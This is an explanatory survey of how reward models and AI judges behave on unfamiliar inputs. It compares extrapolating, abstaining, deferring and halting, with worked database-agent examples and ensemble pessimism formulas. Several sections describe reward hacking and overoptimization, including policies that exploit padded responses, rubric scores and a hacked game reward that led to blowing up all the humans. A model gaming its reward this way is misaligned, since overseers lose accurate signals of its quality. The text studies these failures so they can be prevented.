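# Should value models fail loudly or degrade gracefully on unfamiliar inputs?

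## What a value model is, and four things it can do with an unfamiliar input

A value model is a learned model that scores how good a response, action or outcome is, and developers use its scores to train or steer another AI system. The term covers reward models, which learn from comparisons to put a number on a response, and AI judges, which are language models prompted to give a verdict. Having people grade every output of a training run would be too slow and expensive, so developers collect a limited number of human verdicts and fit a model that predicts the rest.

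Those predictions become doubtful when an input is unlike anything in the collected verdicts. The standard model still returns a number, which looks no different from any other. Designers have four options, each with serious arguments for it: let the number stand, have the model withhold it, send the case to someone else, or stop the whole process.

### From comparisons to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A person sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal response. Their example comes from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president is, one language model answered "Jacob Zuma". A participant preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

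The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and annotators should pick A about 82% of the time. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.20 if the annotator picked A and 1.70 if the annotator picked B. Developers commonly build the model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its output layer with a small component that converts the model's internal representation of the text into one number.

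The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so 102.0 and 100.5 fit the comparison exactly as well as 2.0 and 0.5, and no particular score means "acceptable" or "no idea". The final component also produces a number for any text, including gibberish, so a designer who wants the model to abstain has to add that ability separately.

### What developers do with the scores

The best-known use is training. The AI system in training, which the technical literature calls the policy, writes responses; the reward model scores them; and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model is imperfect, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the policy's starting point, so that the policy maximizes

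average score − τ × KL divergence

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved: take the responses that the policy now gives, and average the logarithm of each one's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose the starting policy gave two answers with probability 0.5 each and training shifted them to 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence is then 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero. Researchers also use the figure as a gauge of optimization pressure, meaning how hard training has pushed on the score.

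Developers can also use the reward model to choose among the policy's responses without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. The same method works for agents, which are language models that call tools and act over many steps. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists reranking and filtering whole trajectories, the records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results, among the uses of a model that can compare them. The reward model in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) returns a score between 0 and 1 and a short critique for the agent to read, and its instructions forbid any hint of the correct answer. A value model can therefore act as a gate at run time, with its score determining whether an agent's proposed plan goes ahead.

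In each of these uses, the value model's score is the proxy reward, and the score its designers would want it to give is the true reward. Nobody observes the true reward directly. The designers have only the sample of verdicts they paid for, and they hope the two rewards stay close on inputs outside that sample.

### How far the training data reaches

The support of a value model is the region of inputs that its training data covers. An input outside it is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD). The support has no sharp boundary, and a model does not become useless as soon as an input falls outside it. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a reward model trained on comparisons of English summaries by translating the source texts and summaries into French, Spanish and German. On the English originals,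 the model picked the better of two summaries 72.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 70.3% when only the source texts were translated, 65.7% when only the summaries were, and 64.4% when both were.

Most of the verdicts on foreign-language summaries were still right, so an unfamiliar input does not necessarily lead to a wrong verdict. A second test should worry a designer more. LeVine and colleagues garbled the English text by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. With light garbling, accuracy fell faster than the model's confidence, and confidence dropped to match only when the garbling was heavy. The researchers do not claim that random word noise represents real-world change, but in their test the model was most overconfident just outside the support, where inputs still looked nearly normal.

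Unfamiliar inputs can come from users or from training. Optimizing a policy for a score changes what it writes and, as Liu and colleagues point out, may lead it to produce responses that were rare or absent in the original comparisons.

### A plan to change a database

Suppose a company has a reward model trained on comparisons of chat answers, such as explanations, recipes, letters and code. The company now uses it to check the plans of an agent that maintains its computer systems. When someone asks the agent to speed up a slow customer database, it proposes to copy the orders table into a new layout, point the website at the copy and delete the original. The plan is clear, polite and well organized, qualities that chat annotators tend to like, and the reward model gives it 3.1, a high score for a chat answer.

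The plan's quality depends on facts that chat comparisons barely cover, such as whether there is a backup and whether another program still reads the old table. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that many reward models were developed on mathematics and code, where a program can often check the final answer, while the quality of an agent's action may depend on the current state, earlier actions and whether anyone can correct a mistake later.

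A test by Wang and colleagues gives some evidence of how badly the 3.1 might mislead. They built 1,171 pairs of agent trajectories, one better and one worse, and asked reward models and AI judges to pick the better. The best of them averaged about 70% across the categories. On the pairs that tested whether an agent properly refused a harmful request, the open reward models that output a single number scored between 49% and 59%, close to chance, although GPT-5 as a judge reached 85%. Judges also often failed to mark down a safety violation that came after a run of harmless steps, an error that closely matches the database case. These numbers should be discounted somewhat, because the refusal category has only 51 pairs, the researchers deliberately made the worse trajectories hard to tell from the better ones, and the current generation of models came out after the test. They still show that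 being good at grading answers doesn't automatically make a model good at grading actions.

The company can arrange for four different things to happen when such a plan arrives.

The model can extrapolate, that is, score the plan as if it were familiar. The 3.1 stands and the agent goes to work.

The value model can abstain, giving no score or a deliberately low one while the process continues. The agent then drops the plan and tries another, perhaps adding an index to the existing table, which speeds things up less but doesn't move any orders.

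It can defer. The plan goes to a stronger model or to the company's database administrator, and that verdict replaces the score.

Or the system can halt. The task stops, and nothing touches the database until someone restarts it.

All four have counterparts in training. Extrapolating means using the doubtful score to update the policy like any other score; abstaining means leaving the response out of the update or giving it a low reward; deferring means getting a new human label; and halting means stopping the run. A person may be involved in both deferral and halting. The administrator who receives a deferred plan decides on that plan, and the agent then continues, whereas a person responding to a halt reconsiders the whole task. The fallback is whatever happens in place of the normal action after the model abstains, defers or halts.

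### Fail fast, degrade gracefully

Engineers argued over similar choices long before anyone trained a reward model. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, a report from the computer maker Tandem, Gray (1985) recommended "fail-fast" software modules, which should either work correctly or "detect the fault, signal failure and stop operating". A fail-fast program checks its inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and stops at the first error, before bad data can spread.

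Stopping did little harm in Gray's designs because a spare module took over, within seconds in the case of hardware. Gray also conjectured that most faults left in mature software are transient, so a second attempt usually succeeds. These remedies don't transfer easily to value models. An ordinary reward model that scores the database plan again will return the same 3.1, as will an identical spare, so the fallback has to be something other than a copy of the model.

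A gracefully degrading system carries on with reduced performance when it loses a part. The term was in use in fault-tolerant computing by 1975, when Borgerson and Freitas's *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems* analyzed what makes such systems crash. Which design suits a system depends largely on what happens when it stops. A nuclear reactor should shut down quickly and safely at the sign of serious trouble, but an air traffic control system needs to keep some service going because aircraft are in the sky. For a value model, graceful degradation means that the quality of its scores declines gradually as inputs become less familiar.

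*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) applied the software ideal to machine learning. It says one might hope that well-designed software would give warnings when it meets unexpected inputs, but machine learning systems "tend to fail silently". The term can confuse readers of the older reliability literature, where a silent failure means the system delivers nothing. In machine learning, and from here on, a silent failure is a wrong score that looks like any other score, and a loud failure is one that alerts someone or something able to respond.

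### Loud is not the same as cautious

It is tempting to treat a loud system as a safe one. The two properties come apart in both directions.

Pessimism lowers a score in proportion to the uncertainty about it. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, the system replaces the score r with r − λs, where s measures uncertainty and λ sets how much it counts. Suppose the deletion plan scores 3.1 with an uncertainty of 1.5, and the modest indexing plan scores 1.2 with an uncertainty of 0.2. With λ = 2, the deletion plan falls to 0.1 and the indexing plan to 0.8, so the agent adds the index. This is cautious, but nobody at the company learns that the reward model was given a plan it couldn't score reliably. If uncertainty is equally high for every ambitious database plan, the agent may keep picking cautious ones for months, and people will notice only that the database never gets much faster.

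If the score stays at 3.1 but a warning goes straight to the administrator's phone, the failure is loud but not cautious, because the agent is already at work and may delete the table before the administrator finishes reading. If the warning goes to a log file that nobody opens, the failure isn't loud either. Halting with an alert is both loud and cautious, while plain extrapolation is neither.

A designer could therefore want a value model to both fail loudly and degrade gracefully, because the first concerns who finds out about a failure and the second concerns how steeply quality falls. The designer would still have to decide what the agent does next.

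### When to rely on the score

That decision has a simple core. Let q be the chance that the score is wrong, G the gain from relying on it if it is right, L the loss from relying on it if it is wrong, and c the cost of the fallback. Relying on the score brings (1 − q)G − qL on average, and the fallback brings −c. Relying is better when (1 − q)G − qL is greater than −c, which rearranges to

q < (G + c) / (G + L)

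The table gives the threshold for the database in three situations, counting the benefit of a successful speed-up as 1. The last column gives the number of comparable plans the model would have to score without error before the company could be 95% confident that the error rate is below that threshold.

| Situation | G | L | c | Rely if q is below | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
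| The company can undo a bad plan; the fallback is free | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 14 |
| A bad plan destroys the orders for good; the fallback is free | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | about 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| The same, but the website is down until someone acts | 1 | 1,000 | 50 | about 0.051 | 58 |

The size of the possible loss matters most. Making the mistake irreversible cuts the tolerable error rate by a factor of about 200. An expensive fallback raises the tolerable rate. If the fallback costs 50, the company should accept a risk about fifty times larger than if it were free, and once the fallback costs as much as the disaster, there is no reason to use it. The cost can also be negative. If a good administrator approves sound plans promptly, deferring captures most of the gain. With c = −0.5 in the first row, the threshold drops from 0.2 to 0.1, because deferring has become better than doing nothing.

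An earlier version of this rule comes from statistics, where C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to classify. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents the two-label case. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, the classifier should name a label only when that label's probability exceeds 0.8. Setting G = 0 and L = 1 in the formula above gives the same answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a version in which the penalty for declining varies from input to input. Value models need that version because holding back on a recipe does much less harm than holding back while the website is down.

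Both rules assume that someone knows q. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to get in practice. That is a little too strict, because the classifier only needs to know which side of the threshold q is on, as the 2020 paper points out. This helps considerably at a threshold of 0.2 but very little at 0.001, where a company would need 3,000 comparable cases and doesn't have them if the input is unfamiliar.

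The formula also assumes that nothing is searching for inputs with wrong scores. Suppose one plan in a hundred wrongly scores higher than every sound plan. For a single plan, q is 0.01. But if the agent writes a hundred independent plans and the system keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a bad plan is 1 − 0.99^100, so q rises to about 0.63 even though the reward model hasn't changed. Training a policy against the score is a longer search of the same kind, and it can lead to overoptimization, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

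## The case for extrapolating: keep scoring and improve how values generalize

People who favor extrapolating would rather improve scores in new situations than withhold them, because a useful system meets such situations all the time. Much of what a maintenance agent proposes, for example, is in some way new. If the company's value model withheld its score whenever a plan looked unusual, the agent would get guidance on routine jobs, where it needs little, but none on the database.

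Caution also has drawbacks in training. Designers worry about reward hacking, in which an agent earns high scores without doing what they intended. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) observe that practical defenses usually keep the policy near a known safe reference, which hinders legitimate improvement as well as hacking.

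Two separate lines of research support extrapolating. One tries to build systems that extend human values correctly to new cases. The other found that ordinary neural networks often degrade gracefully on unfamiliar inputs, which would make it less dangerous to let a value model keep scoring such inputs.

### Extending a value to a new situation

Stuart Armstrong has worked for years on concept extrapolation, which *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. When the concept is a value, Armstrong calls this value extrapolation or, more recently, value generalization. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of mass, a concept that has to be extended once one learns that the world follows special relativity. The company's value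 model might have to extend the concept of a backup, since no chat comparison depended on whether a copy on the same disk counts as one.

Armstrong argues that values are harder to extend than factual concepts because a system can test factual concepts against the world and replace those that predict badly. It has no measurement that would show when its idea of "harm" has stopped matching what people mean, and it can't simply drop the idea. Armstrong calls carrying a learned category forward unchanged "naive generalization" and expects it to fail. So Armstrong, the best-known advocate of value extrapolation, would not accept the database plan's score of 3.1.

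Continuing to provide reward in each new situation is not an easy solution. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes how continual updating can make an agent's motivations fit the reward function too closely, including its errors and edge cases.

In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) aims to solve three parts of value generalization. The system must recognize that a situation is new in a way that matters for values, work out which concepts bear on it, and extend those concepts to a verdict. A system that could do only the first step would stop. If it could also do the second, it could ask a person a well-chosen question. The program's early products would therefore halt or defer, and the whole program depends on detecting unfamiliar inputs.

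One test of this approach uses the video game CoinRun, in which an agent dodges obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" fit the data equally well. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues moved the coin to random places (*CoinRun*, 2023), a standard agent got it in 59.1% of levels, barely more than the 55.5% for a script that only moved right.

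Their own agent used unlabeled images from 50 of the new levels to form two candidate reward functions, one for each reading. A person could then choose between them by comparing a typical picture of success under each, which would provide one bit of information. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. A version that pursued the average of the two candidates, without human input, got it in 65.4%.

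A system that keeps considering both readings is clearly better than one that silently settles on the wrong one. But the algorithm is proprietary, Armstrong's company was among those testing it, and the game had only two plausible readings, while a database plan could have dozens.

### An agent that corrects its own reward

Armstrong's more recent demonstration starts from a value model that has already gone wrong. In a simple game, small human figures need to cross the screen and leave on the right. The player can make the leading figure drill through an obstacle or explode, and an explosion kills that figure and anyone nearby. A yellow score bar grows with each rescue, and a large yellow frowning face, meant as a reproach, appears after each explosion.

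Armstrong trained a reward estimator on the frames around each rescue, and it mostly learned to respond to the yellow bar getting longer. The frowning face covered the bar with a large patch of yellow, so the estimator scored it higher than a real rescue, and a policy trained on those scores blew up all the humans.

To make the correction, the agent first compares the frames its policy scores highest with the high-reward frames in the human demonstrations. A classifier separated these two sets almost at once but took longer to separate early levels from later ones, so the difference was larger than ordinary variation between levels. The agent then adds the suspicious frames to its training data with low labels and learns a second estimate. A policy trained on this estimate drills constantly, which is close to the best strategy. The agent can also hedge by maximizing the lower of the two estimates,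 which saved nearly everyone. Maximizing an average weighted toward the hacked estimate was disastrous.

This method depends largely on detecting unfamiliar frames, and Armstrong acknowledges that a frame that looks nothing like the demonstrations might show either a hack or a clever new way of earning the real reward. Marking down the unfamiliar frames worked because they happened to be bad, but the same rule would mark down an original and excellent database plan.

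A reader who reran the code found that the second estimator scored a growing bar without a rescue about as highly as the first had (0.60 against 0.58), and scored a rescue with the bar frozen near zero. The agent behaved better, but its concept of success was still the yellow bar. Adding edited frames that showed a rescue with a frozen bar, labeled as good, began to shift the concept with as few as 40 frames, but someone had to know which frames to make.

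### Drifting toward a default

The case for leaving an ordinary network running rests largely on Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Many researchers expected networks to be erratic and overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues found that predictions often move toward a fixed value as inputs get stranger, and that this value is close to the "optimal constant solution", the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. A forecaster who had to issue the same forecast every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, would do best to say 30%. More formally, it is the constant f that minimizes the average training loss:

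f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

With squared error, f* is the average of the training targets. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, it is the frequency of each label.

The researchers trained models on eight datasets with three loss functions: cross-entropy for picking a label, squared error for predicting rewards, and a Gaussian loss for predicting a quantity and its uncertainty. They then changed the inputs, for instance by replacing photographs with sketches or by using skin images from patients in other countries. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs and used its score, which is 0.5 if it can't tell them apart and 1 if it always can. The predictions came closer to the constant as this score rose.

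Only one of the eight datasets, a set of Amazon reviews, was text. To make the shift in that dataset stronger, the researchers kept only the shifted reviews that the model got wrong. Models are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may explain some of the drift in the test most like a reward model's work.

Each layer multiplies the incoming features by its weights and adds a bias, which is the same for every input. The proposed explanation is that training aligns the weights with the directions in which familiar inputs vary. An unfamiliar input's features point partly in other directions, so successive layers shrink them until the biases dominate the output. When the researchers calculated what a trained network would output if the features at a late layer were zero, the result closely matched the optimal constant. They also proved that features can collapse in this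 way in a simplified type of deep network.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) contains a related proposition that a foundation model for tabular data gives the same prediction for every query sufficiently far from the training data. The proposition describes the limit of a trend, not an experimental result.

### Choosing the loss so that the default is cautious

A predictable default is useful if the designer can choose it. Kang and colleagues showed how with a ten-class image task in which a correct label earns +1, a wrong label −4, and abstaining 0. They trained a model to predict the reward of each option and had the agent take the option with the highest prediction. A blind guess is right one time in ten, so the default for every label is

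0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The reward predictor's default for abstaining is 0. As the researchers added noise to the images, its predictions drifted toward their defaults and the agent abstained more often, without a separate detector. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because its default is a spread over the ten labels, which don't include abstaining. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images shifted further, the reward predictor outperformed the classifier by a growing margin, and its rewards were closer to those of an ideal policy tuned on the shifted data than to the classifier's.

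Whether the agent stops guessing on unfamiliar images depends on the penalty p for a wrong label. With K equally common labels, the default for each label is 1/K − (1 − 1/K)p, which is negative only when p is greater than 1/(K − 1), or about 0.11 for ten labels. If the designer set the penalty at 0.05, the default would be 0.055 and the agent would keep guessing however strange the images became.

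The company could try something similar by training a model to predict the outcomes of plans and fixing the value of leaving the database alone at 0. If one recorded plan in a hundred lost 1,000 and the others gained 1, the average would be about −9, and a model whose predictions drift toward the average on unfamiliar plans would recommend leaving the database alone. If the records contained only successes, the average would be 1 and the same model would approve every unfamiliar plan.

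A designer can rely less on the default score of a standard reward model, because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores and doesn't determine how the default compares with scores on familiar inputs.

### Inputs that move away from the default

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. In one, they altered images of handwritten digits with a standard attack that changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the model's error. The altered images were more unfamiliar than the originals, yet the predictions moved farther from the constant, and the features inside the network grew instead of shrinking. The attack had probably aligned the inputs with the network's weights.

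The other exception involved no attacker. A model that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted toward the default when the researchers blurred the faces, but it predicted higher ages when they added speckled noise. The researchers suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Armstrong's frowning face affects the reward estimator in much the same way, because it contains a lot of the yellow that the estimator had learned to reward. Models seem to drift toward the default when an unfamiliar input lacks the features they rely on, but not when it has those features in excess. Training a policy against a reward model tends to find inputs with such an excess.

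Architecture also affects how a network extrapolates. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, point out that outputs tend to keep growing instead of leveling off in small networks that have an unbounded numerical output and no normalization layers (which keep internal values in a limited range). One network trained to square numbers between −3 and 3 returned about 1,100 for an input of 200, where the answer is 40,000. Reward models built on modern language models have normalization layers, so their scores are less likely to grow without limit, though a bounded score can still be far too high.

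### A test on reward models

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same tendency in a language model, Llama 2 7B, and found a different default. On questions beyond the model's knowledge, its answers drifted toward the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data, the smaller dataset used to adapt a pretrained model to a task. When the researchers labeled the hard trivia questions "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as the questions got more obscure. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" labels at random had no such effect.

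They then trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. In both versions of the training data, half the familiar examples were correct. When all the unfamiliar examples were correct, the model's scores on unfamiliar test questions drifted toward 1, whether or not the answers were correct. When all the unfamiliar examples were wrong, the scores drifted toward 0.

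The default made a difference when the researchers used reward models to train a policy to write biographies and plot summaries. A standard reward model, trained on answers from GPT-3.5, greatly overestimated the quality of unfamiliar answers. They trained a "conservative" one on answers sampled from Llama 2 itself. Because the sampled model and the reward model had the same gaps in knowledge, the answers on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong and had low labels. With the conservative model, the share of true facts rose from 0.53 to 0.64 in biographies and from 0.54 to 0.80 in plot summaries. Some of that gain may instead have come from training the reward model on answers more like those it would later score.

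This is direct evidence about reward models, but there is little of it. No one seems to have published a replication on a reward model from 2025 or 2026, or on one trained from preference comparisons. The experiment also concerned facts that the underlying language model had never learned. The database plan is closer to the opposite case, because a language model was probably trained on plenty of text about databases but lacks comparisons showing which plans people would want.

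### Do reasoning judges and rubrics generalize better?

If that knowledge is already in the model, a value model that reasons before scoring might use it better. A scalar reward model outputs a score directly, while a reasoning judge writes an analysis first. In *Think Twice* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter scalar model scored 95.1 on RewardBench, a widely used test, but only 70.9 on RM-Bench, which is harder on models that rely on superficial cues. A 14-billion-parameter model that reasoned in two rounds scored 92.1 on RewardBench and 85.9 on RM-Bench. Reasoning did not help at every size, though. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge averaged 64.3 over three benchmarks, behind even the weaker scalar models.

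The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also favors models that write out their assessment, at least for grading each step of a solution. However, the advantage may come from the reasoning, not the written verdict. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), a scalar model with hidden reasoning steps scored 82.8% on RM-Bench, used there as an out-of-distribution test, and beat its generative counterpart.

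These gains are real and are consistent with the agent test in the previous section, where GPT-5 as a judge did far better on refusals than the scalar models. But all of these tests use ready-made pairs, so nothing in them searches for the judge's mistakes.

Training adds that search, and rubrics have held up poorly under it. A rubric breaks quality into a list of criteria for a judge to check. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics was also scored on HealthBench-Hard, a separate benchmark that stood in for the true reward. Its benchmark score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and had fallen by step 600, while its rubric score climbed to 72%. A similar run on science questions lost 22 points from its peak.

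### Where the default ranks

Even if the drift worked perfectly and every strange plan received the same moderate score, the system would still compare that score with others. Suppose the plan to delete the orders table gets the default score of 1.8, and the modest indexing plan, which the model can judge well, gets 1.2. The system picks the deletion plan, and nothing in the score shows that it is a default, so the failure is silent even if the quality of the scores degrades gracefully. In training, a policy would learn to produce unfamiliar plans whenever the default was higher than the score it could get with familiar ones. Rocha and colleagues consider drift in some respects more dangerous than runaway predictions, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion.

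Defenders can reply that the designer chooses the default. Heavier penalties or low labels on unfamiliar examples could lower it to −1, and then the indexing plan would win. This is a good answer for inputs whose scores do drift toward the default. But it makes extrapolation a form of abstaining, because the value model is now designed to give low scores to plans it can't evaluate, and the company again has an agent that avoids anything new. Armstrong's program is meant to solve this problem by giving good new plans high scores, but its demonstrations so far are small games. Until it works elsewhere, a low default protects the company from plans that are merely strange, but much less from plans the agent found because they score well.

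## The case for abstaining: withhold or lower the score when unsure

The system can measure the value model's uncertainty separately and act on it, however high the score is, so a designer who wants low scores on unfamiliar inputs doesn't have to rely on the network drifting toward a low default. In the database case, the agent can write another plan in seconds. The task continues without anyone being woken, and the company loses only the difference between the dropped plan and the next best one.

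Abstaining also makes sense because developers keep the highest-scoring responses, which favors overestimated ones, as with the hundred plans earlier. For the orders table, an overestimate can do far more harm than an underestimate. A designer who can't remove the errors therefore has a reason to make the model err toward low scores.

### Dropping a response or marking it down

Under strict abstention, the value model gives no score and the process ignores the response. If the model instead gives a pessimistic score, the process uses it like any other score. This difference considerably affects a policy in training.

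Much current training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several responses to the same prompt and the algorithm compares them with one another. Each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, show how one unreliable score can affect such a group. A prompt asked for a brief, practical tip. One response gave one, and the reward model scored it 8. Another response, long and full of bold type and repeated buzzwords, scored 20. The group mean was 9, so the brief tip got an advantage of −0.15 and the long response got +1.66. Training would have discouraged the answer the user wanted because the reward model scored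 a different answer too high.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses strict abstention. Two AI judges rate each response, and when their ratings are too far apart, the system replaces that response's reward with the mean of the undisputed ones in its group. The response's advantage is then exactly zero, so the policy learns nothing about it. In the example above, the other two scores must add up to 8, so without the padded response the mean drops to about 5.3, and the good tip is well above average.

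With pessimism, the padded response's score would instead drop, say from 20 to 2. The group mean would then be 4.5, and because the padded response scores below it, training would make padding rarer.

Strict abstention keeps errors out of the update, but it doesn't train the policy to stop writing responses that the value model can't score reliably. If these become common, the policy learns nothing from a growing share of the training run. Pessimism steers the policy back toward the kind of responses the value model was trained on. But if a doubtful response was good, pessimism trains the policy to avoid it, whereas strict abstention leaves the policy about as likely to produce it as before.

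Pan and colleagues take a middle course: their reward model predicts a range for each score, and responses with wide ranges get less weight in the update. This reduced reward hacking compared with standard GRPO across three preference datasets. However, the guarantee that the ranges are wide enough applies to responses like those in the calibration data, so it is weakest for unfamiliar ones.

When the system only selects among responses, strict abstention is harsher than lowering the score. Dropping a response from best-of-N selection is equivalent to scoring it minus infinity, while a response with a lowered score can still be selected if its original score was high enough.

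Pessimism has little effect when every response to a prompt is equally doubtful. Subtracting 3 from each score in a group also subtracts 3 from the mean, so the advantages stay the same, and best-of-N sampling still picks the same response. A uniform penalty matters only where a score has to meet a fixed threshold, as it might at the gate for the agent's plans.

Giving every response in the group the same reward makes all the advantages zero, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *JURY-RL* (2026) considers this option for cases where a formal verifier can't determine whether the policy's most common answer is right. Rewarding the common answer anyway would heavily penalize the other responses. If 90% of the responses agree, each of them gets an advantage of 0.33 while each of the others gets −3, and that penalty grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%. If the majority is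 wrong, training teaches the policy to avoid the few correct answers.

### A formula for pessimism

A pessimistic designer has to decide how far a doubtful score should fall. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an answer from a game against an adversary. In place of a single score, the designer has a distribution p over what the score r might be. It could come from an ensemble, which is a set of separately trained reward models that all score the same response. The adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q to make the average score as low as possible, but has to pay for moving away from p. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

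minimum over Q of [ average of r under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p) ]

Here the KL divergence measures how far Q is from p, and β is the price of moving.

The adversary's best choice, Q\*, multiplies the probability of each score r by e^(−r/β) and then divides by Z, the average of e^(−r/β) under p, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Low scores gain weight and high scores lose it. To see why this is best, substitute Q\* into the total, which for any Q becomes

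β × KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − β ln Z

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The adversary therefore does best by choosing Q\*, and what remains is

pessimistic score = −β ln( mean of e^(−r/β) )

Three rules that developers already used for ensembles are limits or approximations of this formula. When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything, and the score is the plain average. As β approaches zero, moving becomes free, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the result is the score of the worst member. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies this worst-member rule to a method that trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. For values of β in between, expanding the formula gives

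mean − variance / (2β) + terms for lopsidedness and other details of shape

Stopping after the variance gives the third rule, which is exact if the possible scores follow a bell curve.

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the strength of the KL penalty on the policy, which leaves one fewer number to tune. They note that the two quantities serve different purposes and need not match.

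The designer chooses whether the formula is pessimistic. Reversing the signs gives β ln(mean of e^(r/β)), which is at least as high as the average, so uncertainty raises the score. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian derivation leads to this optimistic version when the designer isn't concerned about robustness. The argument for the pessimistic version is that something, such as a policy in training, will search for errors in the score.

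### Ten reward models and two plans

Suppose the company replaces its single reward model with ten. Eight give +2 to the plan to delete the orders table. The other two, which happened to learn something about irreversible changes, give it −2. All ten give the indexing plan 0.5.

| Rule | Deletion plan | Indexing plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Pessimistic score, β = 1 | −0.46 | 0.5 |
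| Variance formula, β = 1 | −0.22 | 0.5 |
| Pessimistic score, β = 0.25 | −1.60 | 0.5 |
| Variance formula, β = 0.25 | −4.49 | 0.5 |
| Worst member | −2 | 0.5 |

At β = 1, the mean of e^(−r) is 0.8 × e^(−2) + 0.2 × e^2, or about 1.586, and the negative of its logarithm is −0.46. In the game, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two dissenters from 20% to 93%, which lowers the average score to −1.73. Adding the penalty of 1.27 for changing the weights gives the same result, −0.46.

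With plain averaging, the majority's scores outweigh the others and the agent deletes the table. With the pessimistic score and any β below about 2.4, it adds the index instead. The indexing plan scores 0.5 under every rule because all ten models agree on it.

At β = 0.25, the variance formula gives about −4.5, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues point out that no reweighting of the members could justify such a number. The formula treats the scores as a bell curve around 1.2 with a tail reaching far below −2, but they sit in two clumps. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of members gives poor estimates of the finer details of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five members. I would be reluctant to follow their advice for a split like this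 one, since the exact formula at least never goes below the lowest score.

All these rules except the average depend on disagreement between the models. If all ten models gave the deletion plan a high score because it was clearly written, a pessimistic rule would give it a high score too. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) finds that estimating the risk of such shared errors requires information from outside the ensemble.

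### Penalizing unfamiliar answers with a single reward model

Training ten large reward models is expensive. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, get a measure of unfamiliarity from one. As a response passes through a reward model, each layer turns it into a set of numbers, its features. Yu and colleagues trained a second, simpler network, called the predictor, to guess the features at the tenth layer. For training they used up to 5,000 ordinary answers to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and they didn't need labels showing which answers were right. The predictor guesses well on answers like these and badly on strange ones, so its error can serve as a penalty:

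cautious score = r − λ × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

Reinforcement learning researchers have long used this kind of error as a reward, to make agents explore new situations. This method uses it as a penalty instead, which is why its designers call it caution.

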